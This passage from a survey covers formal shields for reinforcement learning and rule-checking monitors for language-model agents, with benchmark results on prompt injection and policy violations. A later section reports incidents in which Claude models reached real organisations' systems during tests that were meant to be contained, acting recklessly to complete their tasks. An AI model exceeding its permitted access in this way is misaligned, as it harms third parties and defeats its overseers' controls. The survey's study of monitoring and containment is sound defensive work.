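times. Here |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, ε′ is the permitted error, δ is the permitted chance of a misleading sample, and *H* is the number of steps within which any danger must show itself. For 225 states, five actions, *H* = 10, ε′ = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, this is about 2 billion trials of each action in each state, ignoring a constant factor. These include the dangerous actions, so the theorem gives no protection while the agent is gathering the data. The agent can also learn the critic directly, without a model, but the proof then covers only what happens in the limit of endless learning.

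In small test environments, RECREG reached the required safety level in almost every case. These results are averages over the last 100 training episodes, so they describe agents that have mostly finished learning. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared a version of RECREG that uses exact probabilities with the 2025 shield with risk allowances. RECREG earned more reward in all four environments, including 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid with bombs, probably because its agent doesn't have to learn how to divide an allowance.

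#### Shielding whole manoeuvres

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the safety of whole manoeuvres, called options, such as driving to the next junction on the left. The designer writes safety rules for single steps, such as "don't enter a cell with a pedestrian in it". A critic then learns from experience how likely a manoeuvre is to finish without breaking the rules.

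The shield multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each manoeuvre by its estimated safety, then rescales the results so they add up to 100 per cent. If the policy is equally likely to choose either of two manoeuvres, with estimated safety of 20 and 100 per cent, the shield lowers the first one's probability from 50 per cent to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 per cent. It blocks a manoeuvre only if its estimated safety is zero.

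Ascari and colleagues prove that the equation for a manoeuvre's safety has exactly one solution if the manoeuvre's length is limited. They don't prove that the neural critic finds this solution or that the agent's risk stays below any given level. The designer must supply the manoeuvres and the rules, and the experiments assume that the rules are correct and the sensors are noise-free.

In a simulated town where the agent sometimes has to repeat its last move, the method reduced violations by 75 per cent compared with a shield that checked single steps, and by 98 per cent when its critic was trained in advance. But the data for that training has to be collected before the critic can protect the agent.

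### Proving the formula and learning the numbers

Engineers often know the form of a system's equations but not the numbers in them. For example, they know how stopping distance depends on braking, but not how slippery today's road is. A theorem prover can use the known form of the equations to protect the agent while it gathers data.

The first work in this direction used a single model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) prove a controller safe for a set of equations, then use the method from the previous section to derive runtime checks on its actions and on the model's fit. While the latest observation fits the model, the agent may choose only verified actions. Otherwise it may take any action, because the proof no longer establishes which ones are safe. They call this justified speculative control. The theorem guarantees safety as long as the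 model is accurate.

They tested it on a simulated car following another. After 1,000 training steps, an ordinary learner's policy crashed from 10,644 of 12,848 starting states. The shielded learner's policy never crashed, but from 12,559 starting states it braked so much that it lost the car in front. When the researchers added random shifts in position that weren't in the model, between three and seven starting states led to crashes under the shielded policy. This result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover shifts missing from the model.

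#### Choosing among several verified models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several models, each with its own verified controller. The algorithm discards any model that an observation contradicts, and the agent may take an action only if it is safe according to every remaining model.

Suppose a car has two models, one for a dry road, where it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and one for ice, where it brakes at 4. At first the car must keep to speeds that are safe on ice. If a brake test then measures a deceleration of 7, the algorithm discards the ice model and the car may drive faster. The agent can also choose actions that help tell the models apart, but only if those actions are safe under all the models.

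The theorem guarantees safety from the first step, provided that the correct model is in the original set and some action is always safe under every remaining model. No observation can contradict the correct model, so it is never discarded, and every action the agent takes is safe under it. If the models don't include sensor noise, a bad reading might eliminate the correct model and break this argument. The guarantee also fails if the road is more slippery than in any of the models.

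Fulton and Platzer tested this on car-following with an unknown factor that changed the effect of acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no violations and 204 fewer crashes than justified speculative control.

#### Adaptive shields

A finite list of models can't cover every possible value of a quantity such as braking strength. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove a formula safe for all values at once, then narrow the range while the system runs.

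One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. If the driver commands an acceleration *u*, the train's actual acceleration is θ*u* + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. Let *B* be the strongest braking command, θₗ a lower bound on θ and φᵤ an upper bound on φ. The train can then always brake at θₗ*B* − φᵤ or harder, so at speed *v* it needs at most

*v*² / 2(θₗ*B* − φᵤ)

metres to stop. Suppose *B* is 1 metre per second squared and the train is moving at 30 metres per second. If θₗ is 0.6 and φᵤ is 0.1, the shield has to reserve 900 metres. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.85 and 0.05, it needs only about 560. Nobody has to redo the proof, because it covers every valid pair of bounds. The method also requires that better bounds never turn a state that counted as safe into an unsafe one.

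Measurements are noisy, so a new bound based on them might be wrong. The designer sets a safety budget, the total probability of error allowed, and each such bound uses part of it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a bound from one measurement needs a margin of about 0.48 to keep its chance of being wrong at or below one in a million. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the margin to about 0.05. The agent can learn when to use the budget and how many measurements to combine.

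The agent must make these choices without access to the measured values. Otherwise it could measure the brakes 100 times and keep only the most favorable result. For a similar reason, it can't reuse a measurement in a later control step.

The unknown can also be a whole function, such as the slope of the track at each point. The designer then has to supply a limit on how quickly the slope changes, so that a measurement at one point also bounds the slope nearby. The red button example lacks this kind of knowledge, because nothing connects the effect of one button to that of the other.

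The main theorem guarantees that a run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the safety budget, including while the agent is learning. It assumes that the equations have the right form, the initial bounds are correct and the noise follows the stated distribution. The table shows the rewards that Feng and colleagues measured after training, and the average number of crashes during training without a shield.

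| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed bounds | Reward, learned bounds | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

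Neither kind of shield allowed any crashes, during training or afterwards. Learning the bounds recovered much of the reward lost with fixed bounds. In the bridge task, the robot can detect the bridge only when it is nearby with its lamp on. The robot never learned to cross with fixed bounds, but with learned bounds it approached the river, switched on the lamp and followed the bank until it found the bridge. In all these simulations, the equations had the right form by design, so the results don't show what happens when the form is wrong.

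Engineers could combine this approach with robust shielding. A cautious verified wrapper would protect the real system during data collection, and the robust shield would then use the data. If the wrapper never allowed a certain action, there would be no data on it, and its probability intervals would still run from 0 to 100 per cent. The robust shield would have to treat the action as possibly fatal and keep blocking it unless other knowledge showed it was safe.

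## Can the same methods confine language-model agents?

A tank's valve has two settings and a car's brakes have a measurable strength, so an engineer can list what an agent might do and model what happens next. A language-model agent instead writes text, including tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "refund $50 on order 1234". Companies use such agents to answer customers, book flights and run commands on computers.

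Every part of a shield is harder to supply for a language-model agent. The set of actions is open-ended, because an email can contain any text and a command can start any program. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single command that runs a script may read files and contact websites in ways that are hard to predict from the command. States are hard to label, since whether a customer has agreed to an exchange depends on how someone interprets a conversation. Harm often depends on meaning too, so a program that checks tool calls cannot tell good medical advice from bad.

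Confining an agent is easier than confining a driving system in one respect, though. A refund can be delayed, and refusing it usually leaves things as they were. Halting monitors therefore work here, and they need no model of what the customer will do next.

### Rules that a program can check

Many useful rules depend only on which tools the agent calls, with which arguments and in what order:

- The agent may issue a refund only after checking the refund policy.
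- It may make at most two transfers.
- It may open an order only for the customer who placed it.
- It may not send an email outside the company if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file.

The last rule comes from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026). Its monitor, FORGE, records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, so it doesn't have to interpret the email. To be cautious, it counts everything in the agent's message history as a possible influence.

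Operators often state such rules only in the agent's written instructions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) observes that in realistic benchmarks, some tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids, so a violation produces no error message. On simulated airline tasks, *NOMOS* (2026) found that 66.3 per cent of an unguarded agent's state-changing calls broke the written policy. Under a more lenient reading of the clause about customer confirmation, the figure was 36.8 per cent. Someone has to choose between such readings before a program can enforce the rule.

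### A refund agent under contract

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies assume-guarantee contracts to tool calls. Its system, ContrAgent, builds contracts from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests that a program can run on each action. Two examples are "the agent calls the refund tool" and "the amount is at most $42".

Their worked example is an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is simply "true", so the contract applies whatever the environment does. The guarantee is that an approval occurs, that no refund comes before it, and that no refund exceeds $42. In the temporal logic used for the water tank, with U for "until", this can be written as

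(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42).

The logic here applies to traces that end, as a customer's session does. A monitor reads the session one action at a time and keeps the contract in one of three states:

- ACTIVE means that neither the assumption nor the guarantee is broken beyond repair.
- FAIL means that the guarantee is broken beyond repair and the assumption is not.
- IDLE means that the assumption is broken beyond repair.

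The table follows one session. Xiao and colleagues describe the $50 proposal, and the other rows extend their example.

| The agent proposes | What the monitor finds | State | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | No refund so far, approval still to come | ACTIVE | None |
| A refund of $30 | A refund before approval | FAIL | Block the call and tell the agent to get approval first |
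| Getting approval | Approval has now occurred | ACTIVE | None |
| A refund of $50 | Approved, but over the limit | FAIL | Block the call and explain the limit |
| A refund of $42 | Approved and within the limit | ACTIVE | None, and the customer gets the money |

The monitor checks each call before the tool runs. When it blocks a call, it removes the call from its record, so the contract returns to ACTIVE and the agent can try something else. A contract can instead redirect the agent to a safer action or pass the decision to a human.

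This formula requires an approval in every session, so a session in which the customer only asks about a delivery date ends in FAIL. Another formula in the paper avoids this by also accepting sessions without a refund. The $42 limit applies to each refund separately, so an operator who wants to limit the total also has to limit the number of refunds. The approval predicate should test the approver's answer, not just whether the agent asked.

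Xiao and colleagues also describe a less trivial assumption, that a policy service supplies valid information about what the agent may refund. If the service returns invalid information, the contract becomes IDLE, and even a refund of $5,000 would not violate it. ContrAgent therefore also intervenes when an assumption is broken. It can withhold the invalid reply from the agent, and it attributes the violation to the environment instead of the agent in its report.

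Some guarantees are liveness properties, such as eventually sending a confirmation after every refund. The monitor reminds the agent at the end and records FAIL if the confirmation is still missing, but it cannot make the agent send one. If the rule requires the confirmation to be the agent's very next action, the monitor can block everything else. Two such rules might require different next actions, so ContrAgent checks its contracts for conflicts in advance.

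### How well the contracts worked

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on simulated customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The rules permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
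| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The second model stopped forbidden tasks as reliably as the contracts did, but it also stopped most permitted ones. With a weaker agent, written instructions blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. The weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks under ContrAgent, 68 per cent instead of 90.

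The setting was favourable because the benchmark supplies its procedures as an explicit tree of conditions, which the researchers could compile into contracts. But when they replayed recorded runs of 23 models, the contracts caught only about 75 per cent of the unsafe runs. Nearly all the misses occurred because the contracts had no rule that covered them, and hardly any came from misreading a call.

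Other tests replayed sessions in which 22 models faced prompt injection, meaning text planted in a document or message that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Contracts lowered the success rate of these attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent and interfered with legitimate work 0.8 per cent of the time. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved no malicious tool call. The contracts identified legitimate recipients partly from each task's reference solution, which an operator would rarely have.

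Contracts can also be used to audit finished sessions. In a set of 571 session records, they flagged 87 per cent of the unsafe ones, and 97 per cent of the records they flagged were unsafe. The unsafe records they missed were harmful because of what the text meant, not because of the procedure the agent followed.

On another benchmark, which covers three fields, Claude 3.7 solved between 25 and 60 per cent of the tasks in all four attempts, but it did not solve any task four times without breaking a rule. Most of its successful sessions broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When the researchers ignored that rule, the share of tasks solved four times without a violation rose to 59, 26 and 19 per cent in the three fields. A count of violations therefore means little unless we also know which rules the agent broke.

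### Proofs and judges

ContrAgent applies exact formulas, so the same session always gets the same verdict. But its monitor is ordinary Python code, which stays in the trusted base. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write both the rules and the checking procedure in Lean, and prove that every call the procedure allows satisfies the formal meaning of the rules. The procedure denies a call if any evidence is missing or malformed.

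They wrote 45 rules for 43 customer-service tools and tested them with five language models. Unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, and guarded agents carried out none. Task success was 70.9 per cent when the guard told agents which rule they had broken and 72.7 per cent without a guard, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents told only that their call had failed did slightly worse, at 68.9 per cent.

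A stricter setup, which let agents read data but not change anything, cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. The guard also cannot block harm in the agent's reply itself. In customer service and travel, attacks that did harm through the reply still succeeded in 30.2 per cent of guarded sessions, compared with 41.0 per cent of unguarded ones.

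A monitor that judges one tool call at a time can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent first write a plan as a flowchart of tool calls and conditions. An automated verifier then checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that no path gets stuck. In the paper's example, the verifier rejects a plan before any tool runs because the plan cancels any reservation made within the last 24 hours without checking whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip.

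Checking a plan in advance also helps enforce obligations. If an agent must read back every file it writes, the verifier can reject a plan in which some path skips the read. A runtime monitor covers cases where the agent departs from its plan or the verifier could only partly check it.

In tests with four models, Soteria allowed no violations. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 per cent of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56 per cent with the best alternative, but each task cost more than twice as much as without a guard. The researchers counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces, which makes the absence of violations less impressive. While auditing the results, they also corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones.

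Other guardrails use a second language model to judge whether a call complies with the policy. With one of these, NeMo Guardrails, between 60 and 82 per cent of Soteria's airline tasks were free of violations, depending on the agent's model. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an agent guarded by another such model disclosed an order's details before confirming the customer's identity. The paper's system, Agent-C, uses a logic solver to check each call as the agent writes it, and makes the agent rewrite any call that breaks a rule. With openly available models, the average compliance score was 38 per cent without a guard, 74 per cent with the guard model and 100 per cent with Agent-C.

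Exact checking doesn't help if the rule is wrong. In one Agent-C example, the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The formal version accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists, although Kamath and colleagues call it a faithful translation. Palumbo and colleagues state that translation from ordinary language carries no formal guarantee, and recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a requirement.

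A judging model can still help find such gaps, because it is not limited to requirements that someone has formalised. When Sankar and colleagues had a model review their guarded sessions, it flagged 6.5 per cent of them. Some flags pointed to requirements missing from the formal rules, and others were the judge's mistakes.

For agents that run commands, Sistla and colleagues infer the action from its effects. Their system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests, and records what the command tries to do. It applies the changes only if the rules allow all of them. On two sets of programming tasks, it blocked every attack whose actions it could trace, and wrongly blocked 2.3 and 5.0 per cent of the harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues add that no formal guardrail can prevent a purely semantic attack, one that breaks no rule about files or data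 flows, without making the agent less useful.

### When containment is only assumed

Palumbo and colleagues give two conditions for their guarantee. Every relevant action must pass through the monitor before it takes effect, and the monitor's record of events must be accurate. For a software agent, the first condition means that no connection to the outside world may bypass the monitor.

People can easily be wrong about what an agent can reach, as events in 2026 showed. In September, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests. The tests were supposed to run in a simulation without internet access, and the models had been told this, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. The models were also running without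 the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) explains that testing without these safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. This is an assume-guarantee argument, and its assumption was false because the tests had an open internet connection that neither Anthropic nor the company that built them knew about. Checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the tests while they ran, would have helped reveal the connection sooner.

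Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real and acted recklessly to complete their tasks. An agent that behaves well when containment fails is therefore a second line of defence, but there is no proof that it will behave well.

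### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of assurance to much more capable systems. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
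- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

A shield needs a world model, a specification and a verifier, and so does the refund agent. The refund agent's world model covers little more than orders and payments, its specification is the contract, and a theorem prover can check the result. An AI system that advised doctors would need a world model of how doctors and patients respond to advice, and a specification of what counts as harming them.

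Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols but not about the physical world. He thinks the most worrying threats from AI involve systems that are too complex to model and whose starting conditions nobody could measure precisely enough for a proof. He also doubts that AI will make such proofs much easier in time to matter.

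Supporters reply that the guarantee was always relative to a model, as in bridge design, and that the model can be conservative instead of exact. Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, defends it along these lines in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

The reply works for bridges because engineers know the relevant forces and can add a safety margin. It is much less convincing for an agent that talks to people, because if the model allowed for every possible human reaction, almost no action would be permitted. The read-only agents that completed 12.5 per cent of their tasks are a mild example of this problem. Zheng and colleagues also warn that symbols often match physical reality only incompletely in open-ended environments, and that better perception alone cannot remove the resulting uncertainty.

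Dickson's doubt about AI's help with proofs has held up less well, since Claude's proofs about open-source libraries show that language models can already do much of this work. Language models can also draft specifications and world models, but a proof checker cannot verify that a specification matches what people want or that a world model matches how the world behaves.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the proposal since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Ammann writes that the original aim was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical settings. The programme's Technical Area 2 was to develop a general-purpose workflow for building such systems, including the machine learning it required.

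ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that part as cancelled. In an interview, ARIA (2025) explained that the programme would probably not have selected any team for its second phase. The programme's leaders expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon, which weakened the case for a dedicated machine-learning team.

ARIA has since expanded Technical Area 1, which develops tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Ammann now directs the programme, which plans to release the tools as open infrastructure and will probably apply them first to cybersecurity and microelectronics. These are sensible starting points because people designed the software and chips and can describe much of their behaviour exactly.
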